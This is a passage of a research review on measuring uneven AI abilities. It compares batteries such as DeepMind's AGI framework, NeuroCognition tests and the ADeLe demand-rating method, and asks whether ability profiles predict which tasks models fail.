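A second battery, still largely a plan, would compare AI systems with people more carefully. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets it out and lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

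Each system would attempt a range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks would be kept private so that developers could not train on them. An independent party would audit them. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would attempt the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of these people it beat.

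The paper shows profiles only for three invented systems. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announced the framework in March, also launched a public competition to build the tests. Good benchmarks already exist for some faculties, but there are large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. Most people would also score below the median on at least one faculty. If scores on any two faculties correlate at 0.5, roughly the figure for human intelligence tests, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten faculties. A system that scores below the median on some faculty is therefore not necessarily more uneven than a person.

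Researchers could use the planned data to calculate the scatter of each person's ten scores and see how many people are as uneven as the system. They would need the original scores as well as the percentages, because a system slightly worse than everyone in the sample and one far worse would both get a zero.

### Three tests from neuropsychology

Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor in their factor analysis of 156 models. They also gave ten models from 2025 their NeuroCognition battery, which consists of three tests that psychologists use on people.

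- **Raven's matrices** test abstract reasoning. The player works out the missing figure in a three-by-three grid.
- **Spatial working memory** tests the ability to keep track of a changing situation. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid any box that cannot contain one.
- **The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test** measures flexibility. The player sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and has to notice when the rule changes.

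Each test had text and image versions. The models do not retain earlier turns, so each prompt in the box and card tests included the full history of moves. Eleven people took these two tests, and nine took each text version of the matrices. The human average for the image matrices, 81 percent, came from earlier research.

On text, the best models matched or beat people on all three tests. On images, models did worse on all three, and several scored close to zero on the hard version of the box test. The box test score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of tokens found with the share of moves that were not avoidable errors. People averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see the history, as the models could. Models did best on the card test, where more of them scored in the human range. On its image version, the weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right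 rule, when they stopped following it or returned to a rule that the feedback had already excluded.

The models compare well with people on text partly because people solved only 43 or 44 percent of the text matrices, which replace figures with strings of symbols. A model can beat that score without being especially good at abstract reasoning. The human average is also uncertain by about 6 points because it comes from only nine participants.

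On Haznitrama and colleagues' box test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only a picture of the boxes, but 0.99 when the prompt also described the same situation in words. GPT-5 seems to have misread the pictures, which fits the visual errors on Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions. Haznitrama and colleagues instead conclude that people have trouble remembering information, while models have trouble manipulating information they already have. That explanation seems less likely, because the description should not have helped nearly as much if GPT-5 could not manipulate the information.

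Results can also be unstable. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version, but the standard deviation across three identical runs was 0.38, so a single run would be very weak evidence of its ability.

### Training data, answer formats and tools

A person who does well on the card test probably has the ability it was designed to measure. But an AI system's score, good or bad, can have causes that psychologists seldom need to consider when testing people.

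Tests for people are usually short, and many have been public for decades. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, warn that language models have probably seen these tests, or close copies, in training. A model could then pass a test of understanding people's beliefs by recognising a familiar type of story, but fail to work out what people believe in a new situation.

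Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they define tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so testers can reword a question or write a new one. A model that has only memorised answers should then do worse. This is a good defence if testers compare individual questions as well as averages. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes an experiment that added irrelevant context to benchmark questions for 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Scores on individual questions moved by almost seven percentage points on average, but gains and losses cancelled out, so the typical average moved by less than one point. Private tests like those Google DeepMind plans would be a stronger safeguard.

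The answer format can also affect scores a great deal. When Haznitrama and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options from the text matrices and asked for a written answer, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 56 to 38.5 percent on the same questions, while GPT-5's rose from 54 to 60.5 percent. GPT-5's change could be due to chance, but Claude's is too large for that. A tester using only multiple-choice questions would have rated the two models about equal.

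A zero on one of these batteries can depend on how the tester presented the task. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no credit for adaptation, and their example of an adaptation task is the Wisconsin card test. But Haznitrama and colleagues found that models came closest to human performance on that same test. Their version included the full history and came in both text and images, which may explain the difference.

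Missing tools cause a similar problem. AGI Society notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that kept its earlier reasoning available between requests. Someone who uses Astra in software that preserves this reasoning would learn little from the lower score.

Hendrycks and colleagues would still count such a gap as a weakness, and they call workarounds for it "capability contortions". A long prompt containing everything from earlier sessions can substitute for memory, and a search engine can make up for unreliable recall, but they think both hide what the model lacks. They expect long prompts to fail on jobs that require weeks of accumulated information. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use, although they concede that a memory test with internet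 access becomes a test of searching.

Whether to test an AI system with tools depends on the purpose of the test. Someone studying what a model has learned should remove the tools, but a hospital should test the system exactly as its staff will use it. An ability profile is of limited use to either if it doesn't specify which tools the system had.

### Human categories and equal weights

The human list of abilities may not suit AI, even when the tests are well designed. CHC theory groups tasks together because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. Language models' abilities may not group the same way, and Ilić and Gignac's attempt to fit four human factors to them failed. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) asks whether applying CHC theory to such systems is a category error.

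Burnell and colleagues reply that their framework concerns what a system can do, not how it does it. This is a fair reply to the charge of a category error, since a calculator gives correct answers even though it does not do arithmetic the way a schoolchild does. But if Mitchell is right that skill carries over to similar tasks in people but not in AI, the reply is less convincing when someone uses a score to predict performance on tasks outside the test.

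Reynolds similarly accepts CHC theory as a checklist that stops a battery from repeatedly testing the same kind of task. Treating the scores as measures of underlying abilities requires further evidence, and so does using them to predict performance at work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds, in the theory's favour, that psychologists did not devise it to reach a verdict about AI. But the tests were adapted and the weights chosen later, and those choices affect the result.

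Equal weighting is the easiest of these choices to criticise, because ten points for mathematics and ten for speed may not represent equal amounts of ability, and a buyer may not care about both. GPT-5 would have scored 68 percent instead of 57 if speed and memory storage had been left out. Google DeepMind does not list speed as a separate faculty because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections.

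As with J, the choice of list of abilities affects the measured unevenness. Hendrycks and colleagues have three scores for memory, while Google DeepMind has one. Averaging GPT-5's three memory scores into one would raise its overall average from 57 to 65 and lower the standard deviation of its scores from 31 to 28.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights would be reasonable. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they recommend publishing the whole profile because a system could score 90 percent overall and still retain nothing from one day to the next. Fourati's generalised means are meant to make such a gap lower the overall score more. Publishing the profile lets readers apply their own weights, but the results still depend on how the abilities were divided and which tasks were selected.

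### Cognitive dark matter

Some weaknesses may be missing from the profile because nobody tests for them. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) use the title phrase for abilities that shape human behaviour but are hard to infer from the text and images people produce. Their examples include metacognition, flexibility, lifelong learning, common sense and emotional intelligence. A published proof, for instance, seldom records when its author noticed a mistake and changed course. They argue that models learn such abilities poorly because the training data contain little evidence of them. Developers then overlook the weakness, because few of the benchmarks they published with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 test these abilities.

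Mineault and colleagues asked these models, or closely related ones, for a web application for practising three simple chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for the board but often set up illegal positions on it. The program already included chess software that could have checked the positions, but the models did not use it for this. The researchers regard this as a failure of metacognition, and expect that later models may not make this particular mistake.

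Their broader evidence compares the length of tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time with the length it completes half the time, where length is how long the tasks take people. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the first length would be about 0.32 times the second. For models from GPT-4 onwards the ratio is about 0.2, and for people it is 0.04. A lower ratio means success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If all the curves follow a Weibull distribution, a common statistical form, models would succeed about 16 percent of the time, and people about 32 percent, on tasks four times as long as those they complete half the time.

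Mineault and colleagues think people do better on long tasks partly because they notice and correct their errors. That is plausible, but a mixture of skilled and unskilled people would show the same gradual decline in success as tasks get longer, even if none of them corrected anything. The skilled people would keep succeeding at lengths where the others failed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same individuals across tasks of different lengths.

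A lack of data and tests also cannot fully explain jaggedness. Mineault and colleagues place visual perception, which has plenty of data and benchmarks, in the group of abilities that AI has largely mastered. But models had the most trouble with images in NeuroCognition and on Google DeepMind's exam. Mineault and colleagues put cognitive flexibility in their least explored group, yet the models did best on the card test, which was designed to measure it. One could reply that counting objects belongs under scene understanding, which they rate as only partly mastered, and that a card game captures little of the flexibility people need in life. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test, because almost any result could then fit it.

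To fill the gap, Mineault and colleagues propose training AI on records of human thought, such as eye movements, people thinking aloud and brain activity. They expect this to make AI less jagged and its remaining failures easier to anticipate. No large enough dataset exists yet, so nobody has tested this for the abilities they have in mind.

### Weak scores and failure at work

None of these batteries has yet shown that a weak score predicts failure at real work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their total score does not directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect a connection. They argue, for example, that a system that cannot plan would struggle with long projects. But they say that researchers still have to demonstrate the connection, and they consider tests on the actual work essential before anyone deploys a system.

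Prunty and colleagues estimated the abilities of six AI systems from questions rated for the demands they make, and asked 410 employees in six kinds of work which abilities their main activities require. They combined the two in a weighted average to measure how well each system suits each activity. The systems' scores varied more between abilities than between model families, and different kinds of work relied on a similar core of abilities. If these findings hold generally, an ability profile may help more in deciding which tasks to give to AI than in choosing between models.

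The suitability scores are only comparative. They don't give the probability that a system will succeed at a task or show whether it meets the minimum the task requires. Prunty and colleagues checked their method on simulated systems whose abilities they knew, and they recommend using the scores to decide what to try first.

A direct test would have to cover several clearly different systems because, as Reynolds points out, a study of one system has nothing to compare it with and so cannot show that its scores predict anything. A firm that only wants to know whether one product works can skip the profile and test the product on a sample of its own cases. Trusting a general argument instead can go badly wrong. Companies that sell legal research tools claimed in their advertising that the tools' design kept them from inventing facts, but a later evaluation found such errors in more than 17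 percent of queries.

Memory storage would be a good ability to test first, because GPT-5 scored zero on it and the prediction is clear. If workarounds for memory fail on long jobs, a system that relies on them should do much worse on a project lasting weeks than one with lasting memory, even if the two are equally good at hour-long tasks. Results on shorter work suggest that any such limit is further away than Hendrycks and colleagues' word "amnesia" might imply. According to Mineault and colleagues, the length of task that the leading model completes half the time grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

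## Predicting failures from rated task demands

A hospital or a bank needs to know which of an AI system's answers are likely to be wrong, and an average score is little help with that. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, scored 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics competition, but that score barely helps predict whether the model will solve a particular AIME problem, even an obviously easy one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give this example in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* and propose an alternative called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They rate how much of each ability a question requires, measure how much of each ability a model has, and use the ratings to predict which questions it will get wrong. Nature published a revised version under the same title in April 2026, with many further tests in its supplement.

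### Rating the questions

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, which are written scales with a description and examples for each level. Eleven cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared in books or online, and volume is how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, a question that asks for ten simple sums, all of which must be right, requires no more skill at arithmetic than one sum but has a higher volume. A separate number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75 percent for a question with four options.

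Each rubric gives a question a demand level from 0 (the ability is not needed) to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten should be able to answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and so on. The ratings follow this rule only loosely, so the levels are better read as judgements of relative difficulty. In the Sally–Anne test, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker says where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean one person in a thousand could do it, but most children pass the test by about the age of five.

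The researchers collected 16,108 text-only questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated every question on every rubric, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check these, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions per rubric. Three people rated each question, then discussed and settled their larger disagreements. On an index where 0.7 usually counts as good agreement, agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before discussion, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings averaged 0.86. Some individual disagreements were large. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the people rated the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4.

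### Measuring an ability

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's abilities by giving it all the questions and tracking how its success rate falls as the demand level rises. Most questions require several abilities at once, so at each level of the ability being measured, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates and define the model's ability as the demand level at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions.

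An ability measured this way depends much less on the mix of questions than an average does. Llama answered 62 percent of those questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 question would lower that average to below 40 percent, but it wouldn't change Llama's success rate at any level, or its ability. Unlike in factor analysis, the result also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study. It does depend on an assumption about very hard questions, because the fit includes an imaginary point at level 20 with zero success, which gets half of the total weight. Abilities above 5, which some of the better models have, are therefore partly guesswork.

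The curves also differ in slope. Those for attention are steep, so a model that can handle level 3 will usually succeed well below that level and fail well above it. Those for knowledge of the social sciences are much flatter, so models miss many low-demand questions and answer many high-demand ones correctly. A profile of 18 ability scores does not show this unevenness within a single ability.

Demand levels can explain puzzling results. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 61.8 percent on the easy version of OlymMATH, a collection of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and 13.3 percent on the hard version. One could cite these scores to argue either that the model can reason or that it can't. Zhou and colleagues found that the easy problems mostly require reasoning at about level 3, and that more of the hard ones require level 4. The model's ability lies in this range, where its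 success rate falls fastest as demand rises, so a large drop was to be expected.

### One question worked through

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with an imaginary system that has only four abilities.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
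| Chance of meeting this demand | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

They predict that the system will fail, because its second ability is two levels too low. The averages would suggest the opposite, since average ability is 2.25 and average demand is only 1.25. The last row of the table uses the standard logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x is ability minus demand.

In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues combine the chances into a single prediction with a generalised mean of the kind Fourati uses, in which a lower exponent r gives more weight to the lowest chances. The full formula has 19 terms, one for each rubric and one for the chance of guessing correctly. With only the four chances above, the result is 67 percent for an ordinary average (r = 1), 57 percent for r = 0.25 and 52 percent for the geometric mean (r = 0). Only a rule close to taking the lowest chance, 12 percent, clearly predicts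 failure. The confident verdict in the example therefore assumes that a model's weakest ability largely determines whether it succeeds, which would need to be tested on real models.

### Familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each model instead of using this formula. A random forest averages the output of many decision trees. Each forest uses a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly.

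They compared the random forest that uses demand ratings with two predictors that use the wording of the question instead. One is another random forest, which takes a numerical summary of the words as input. The other is a small Llama model that they trained on the full text of the questions. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model whose results it had to predict. The forest with the demand ratings took four seconds, not counting the work of rating the questions.

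The table shows AUROC, then calibration error, each averaged over all models with more weight on the more accurate ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the model succeeded.

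| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of the words | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings ranked questions no better than the trained Llama model but gave more accurate probabilities. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, the summary of the words did slightly worse than chance, probably because it had learned which wording was associated with success in the old benchmarks. A model's average score, the usual basis for predictions, has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every question the same probability.

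Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not the share of predictions that were correct. The AUROC for GPT-4o was lower on new tasks (0.85) and new benchmarks (0.83).

### The fifteen models

The models came from three families:

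- **OpenAI:** Babbage-002, Davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1
- **Meta:** Llama 3.2 in four sizes, from 1 to 90 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B
- **DeepSeek:** four versions of the Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters

The newest models tested are from December 2024 and January 2025, so they are almost two years old and several generations behind the best current systems. Across all the models, accuracy on the whole set ranged from 10 percent for Babbage-002 to 84 percent for o1.

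The models' age matters because the method worked less well for those that reason at length before answering, as today's leading models do. In this study, those were OpenAI's o1 models and the four from DeepSeek. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings predicted GPT-4o's results with an AUROC of 0.83, but o1's with only 0.71. The trained Llama model reached 0.70 for o1, so the ratings were barely better at ranking questions by how likely o1 was to answer them correctly, though the probabilities they gave were still much more accurate. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a shortage of very hard questions and to gaps in the combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover. Better coverage might well help, but it would have to be tested with current models to find out how much.

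An AUROC of 0.71 would leave a hospital with a lot of checking. Suppose a system like o1 answers 1,000 questions and gets 160 wrong, and the staff want to catch 80 percent of the errors by checking the answers with the lowest predicted probabilities. If the predictions for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, the staff would have to check about 440 correct answers as well as 128 wrong ones, and would still miss 32 errors. With o1's AUROC of 0.85 on familiar tasks, they would check only about 220 correct answers to catch as many errors. A hospital would therefore do much better with a predictor trained on its own kind of cases than with one trained on other people's benchmarks.

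### What remained unpredictable

The calibration data in Zhou and colleagues' supplement let us estimate how many of o1's failures were surprising given its other results. On familiar tasks, the predictor gave o1 a more than 90 percent chance of answering correctly for 8,926 of the 16,108 questions. If the average chance for these questions was about 95 percent, and the probabilities were as accurate as they seem, o1 got roughly 450 of them wrong, which would be more than a sixth of its 2,500 or so errors. These failures would have been surprising even with a detailed profile of o1, a large set of past results and familiar tasks.

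Some of the errors are probably impossible to predict from ratings of this kind. Models can guess correctly on a multiple-choice question or remember an answer from their training data, and many give different answers to the same question at different times. Two phrasings of a question usually get the same ratings, so the predictor cannot detect when a model answers one and fails the other, a kind of unevenness that users notice. Mistakes in the ratings and the automatic marking also add noise, and without them the method would do somewhat better than these results suggest.

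Zhou and colleagues also tried a predictor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, without any rating of ability or knowledge. It reached an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Much of what looks like a strength or weakness in a benchmark score may therefore be due to how long the questions are, how common they are and what format they use.

### A full profile or a single rating of difficulty

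The ratings could predict failure simply because they reflect how hard a question is overall. If so, a system's elevation, its average ability, would be all one needs to know about it, and the shape of its profile would be irrelevant. A comparison in the supplement helps test this explanation. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and trained predictors on that rating alone.

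| Predictor's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating of difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| All ratings except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| All ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |

(The captions for new tasks and new benchmarks seem to be swapped in the supplement, but the single rating's AUROC is almost the same in both.)

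The full set of ratings was clearly better on familiar and new tasks. On new benchmarks, the single rating accounted for about four fifths of the improvement over chance, and the ratings of ability and knowledge raised AUROC by only 0.03. Even this gain may not be entirely due to shape, because sixteen ratings together probably measure overall difficulty more precisely than one rating on a five-point scale. A stricter test would replace the single rating with the average of the ratings on all 18 rubrics.

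With r = 0.25, the best of the three values, the untrained formula had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.838 for the random forest on familiar tasks. The formula did only slightly better than the forest with a single difficulty rating, although this comparison is slightly unfair to the formula because the forest had learned from each model's results. The explanation that a model fails because one ability is too low seems to account for only part of what the forest learned.

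The demand ratings also overlap heavily. Questions that require a lot of abstraction usually require logical reasoning and metacognition too, and two of the correlations with abstraction are above 0.8. With only six of the inputs, the predictor's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.742, almost the same as with all 19. Eighteen separate scores therefore make a profile look more detailed than it is. When two demands nearly always occur together, the results don't show which one caused a failure.

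Some evidence suggests that models fail for different reasons. Logical reasoning was the second most useful input for predicting the Llama models' results, but it was not among the ten most useful for the DeepSeek models. Such rankings can be unstable when the inputs are correlated, so this is only weak evidence that the shape of a model's profile differs between families.

### Language models as raters

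The average AUROC hardly changed when DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions instead of GPT-4o (0.835 on familiar tasks and 0.739 on new benchmarks). A much smaller Llama model made worse ratings, which still gave 0.803 and 0.714. The choice of rater could matter because GPT-4o might underrate the demands it misses, and the predictions would then miss the failures those demands cause. However, GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models whether it or DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions, and GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters were almost unrelated to its own failures.

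These checks show that the results don't depend on one particular rater. They don't rule out the possibility that all language models overlook the same demands, and the human check covered only 50 questions per rubric. How well the ratings predict failure is the better test, because ratings that missed the real causes of failure would predict it poorly. The ratings are useful predictors, but less so on new benchmarks, which matter most to someone with a new use for AI.

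### Abilities needed at work

Prunty and colleagues, the Cambridge researchers who asked employees which abilities their work requires, used a similar method. They start from the premise that predictable failures are manageable, so a weaker system that fails systematically may be more useful than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably.

The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash independently rate 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks on 18 abilities that people use in ordinary jobs, such as memory, planning and reading emotions. They dropped two abilities because the models' ratings did not agree. One was attention and inhibitory control, and the other was prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later. For the remaining 16, the rank correlation between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. These correlations are less reassuring than the agreement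 index in the ADeLe study. The ratings were usually within one level of each other, but this is easy to achieve when most ratings are low, as they were here.

Many of the 16 abilities nearly always occurred together, so Prunty and colleagues merged them into eight. They then estimated each system's abilities with measurement layouts, which are statistical models that infer abilities from a system's right and wrong answers. These models give a range of plausible values for each ability, and the range is wide when the questions contain little information about that ability.

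### Averaging abilities or taking the weakest

A measurement layout needs a rule for questions that require several abilities. With an averaging rule, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. With a weakest-link rule, the ability that falls furthest short decides the result. Prunty and colleagues use a formula that covers both and everything in between:

z = α − (1/τ) ln[ Σ e^(−τm) / K ]

Here m is ability minus demand, and the sum runs over the K abilities that the question requires. α sets the general success rate, and the probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−z). The formula becomes an ordinary average of the m values as τ approaches zero, and approaches the lowest m value as τ increases.

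The predicted chance of success for the imaginary system with abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 depends heavily on how the values of m are combined. The question required only the second and third abilities, for which m is −2 and 3. If α is zero, averaging gives z = 0.5 and a 62 percent chance of success. With τ = 1, z is −1.31 and the chance is 21 percent. If only the weakest ability counts, the chance is 12 percent.

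Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 after a test on 20 simulated systems whose true abilities they knew. For each value of τ, they simulated the systems' answers and checked how well they could recover the abilities. The average correlation between true and estimated abilities rose from 0.79 with averaging to 0.84 at τ = 1 and 0.85 at τ = 2. They chose 1 over 2 because the correlation for the ability that was hardest to recover rose from 0.61 with averaging to 0.76 at τ = 1, then fell to 0.72 at τ = 2.

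The researchers used the same rule to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so this test shows which rule makes abilities easiest to measure, not which rule real systems follow. They acknowledge this and leave the question to future work. The ADeLe supplement has a little evidence from real models. The untrained formula had an AUROC of 0.757 with r = 0.25, compared with 0.741 for the ordinary average and 0.738 for the geometric mean. This suggests that weak abilities count for more than they do in an ordinary average, but strengths can still partly compensate. The differences are small, and a rule that suits exam questions may not suit jobs.

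In the simulations, a single system's answers also gave a much better estimate of its profile's shape than of its elevation. The correlation between true and estimated shape was 0.92 under every version of the model. For elevation, the correlation was 0.12 when each system had its own α, because raising all the abilities and lowering α by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Estimating a single α for all the systems together raised the correlation for elevation to 0.98.

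### Six systems with similar profiles

The six systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini. All but Gemini 3.1 Pro are smaller, cheaper models, and none belongs to the current generation. The table shows the average results for all six.

| Ability | Estimated ability | Questions that require it | Accuracy on those questions |
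|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (factual knowledge) | 5.59 | 99% | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 42% | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 100% | 58.8% |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.70 | 100% | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (remembering events) | 3.23 | 50% | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 94% | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning (causes and the uses of objects) | 1.22 | 92% | 56.8% |
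| Object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) | 0.29 | 36% | 45.8% |

The estimates for the eight abilities span more than five units, while the averages for the six systems range only from about 2.6 to 3.7. Systems from both companies were good at facts, language and social understanding, and worse at planning and reasoning about objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning, far above the next best at 2.37, but it had broadly the same strengths and weaknesses as the others.

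The systems plausibly share a profile, but the size of the gaps between their abilities is uncertain. Accuracy on questions that require instrumental reasoning was about 2 percentage points lower than on those that require factual knowledge, yet the estimated abilities differ by more than 4 units. Almost every question requires both, so raw accuracy can't separate the two abilities, and the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model and its rule for combining abilities. The highest and lowest estimates are also more than three standard deviations from the average of the distribution used to generate the simulated systems. The simulations probably included no abilities that extreme, so they don't show how well the method can measure them.

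If all systems share a similar ability profile, such as being weak at planning, the shape of one system's profile would help to predict which tasks the others will fail. It would not explain why one system fails more often than another.

### Suitability is not a probability

For the other half of the study, the 410 employees chose the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five abilities they considered most essential. Prunty and colleagues calculated a system's suitability for an activity as the geometric mean of the system's abilities, weighted by these points.

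The points show how important an ability is, but not how much of it the work requires. Suppose two employees each give half their points to planning and half to language, but one schedules meetings and the other plans hospital evacuations. A system would get the same suitability score for both jobs, even if it were good enough for only one of them. To turn the score into a probability of success, researchers would have to rate the demands of the work, as they did for the benchmark questions, and compare the predictions with what happened when people used the system.

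The scores also reflected elevation more than shape. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash always came second, which is also their order by average ability. On a logarithmic scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores ranged only from about 4.1 to 4.6 across activities, while the four weakest systems scored between 1.7 and 3.4. The main reason is that the jobs relied on much the same abilities, such as planning, memory and language. A firm that chose the system with the highest average ability would have picked the most suitable one for every activity.

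Some weaker systems were exceptions. GPT-4o mini, for example, did relatively well at building rapport, which depends more on social understanding and language. Changing the rule for combining abilities had little effect on which system ranked first. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place for only one activity, administration, and only when the rule let strengths make up for weaknesses to an extreme degree. But the ranking is little help in predicting how often the best system would fail, because it could be the most suitable of the six for an activity and still be too weak at one essential part of it.

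### From benchmarks to real work

The evidence for both methods comes almost entirely from benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long answers or more than one valid answer because a program could not mark them reliably. That excludes much of what people use AI for, such as drafting a letter or planning a project. Their questions also contain no images, a known weak point of current models. Prunty and colleagues tested the models without the external memory and tools that many products now include, which could make up for some of the weaknesses they found.

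Real work may also require different abilities from an AI system than from a person. Programmers told Prunty and colleagues at Cambridge which abilities they use, but a language model may write the same code using different ones. The researchers accept that they cannot settle this with their framework, and that only results from actual use will show where a description of human work is misleading about AI systems.

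A hospital could run such a test fairly cheaply by rating a few hundred of its own cases with the rubrics, recording the predicted probability of a correct answer before the system responds, and having doctors mark the answers. If errors were concentrated among the cases with low predictions, staff could safely spend less time on the rest. The closest either study came to this test was when Zhou and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, and the predictions were weakest there.

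### Shape and scatter

These studies provide moderate evidence that the shape of a model's ability profile predicts its failures. A model's results on questions with various demands help predict which new questions it will fail, and separate ratings for each demand predict this better than a single difficulty rating. The advantage is large on familiar tasks and small on new benchmarks, and some of it may come from measuring difficulty more precisely. School psychologists similarly found that the shape of a child's profile improved predictions slightly, while scatter did not.

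Neither group set out to test whether scatter predicts failure. That would require comparing the failure rates of systems with the same average but different scatter. The ADeLe predictors can't replace that comparison, because each was trained on a single model, whose scatter is the same for every question.

The imaginary system with abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 shows why evidence about shape doesn't carry over. A second system with abilities 1, 4, 2 and 2 would have the same average and scatter, but it would have a 50 percent chance of meeting the demand for level 4 in the second ability, compared with 12 percent for the original system. If a question required level 4 in the third ability instead, those chances would be reversed. Knowing the scatter wouldn't help someone choose between the two systems, but they could choose easily if they knew both profiles and the question's demands.

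A system with very uneven abilities can still fail predictably. If its success rate drops sharply once a task demands more than its ability, it would seldom surprise a user who knew its ability profile. A system with equal abilities would be much harder to predict if its success rate fell only gradually as demands rose. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee predictability either, since o1 was more accurate than GPT-4o but its failures on new benchmarks were harder to predict.

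Zhou and colleagues' data would allow a first test of whether a model's scatter, the standard deviation of its abilities, is linked to its failures. For each of the 15 models, a researcher could calculate scatter from half of the tasks, then count all errors on the other half and, separately, the errors that the predictor had given less than a 10 percent chance. With average ability held constant, a link between scatter and all errors would suggest that uneven models fail more often, and a link between scatter and the unexpected errors would suggest that their failures are more surprising. A firm answer would require far more than 15 models from three families, as well as harder questions that current systems still get wrong.

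## Formal models and arguments linking unevenness to risk

Nobody seems to have compared the failure rates of AI systems that have the same average ability but differ in how uneven their abilities are. Formal models can show which assumptions would make an uneven system more dangerous or safer than an even one, but they can't replace an empirical comparison.

### Gaps between known points

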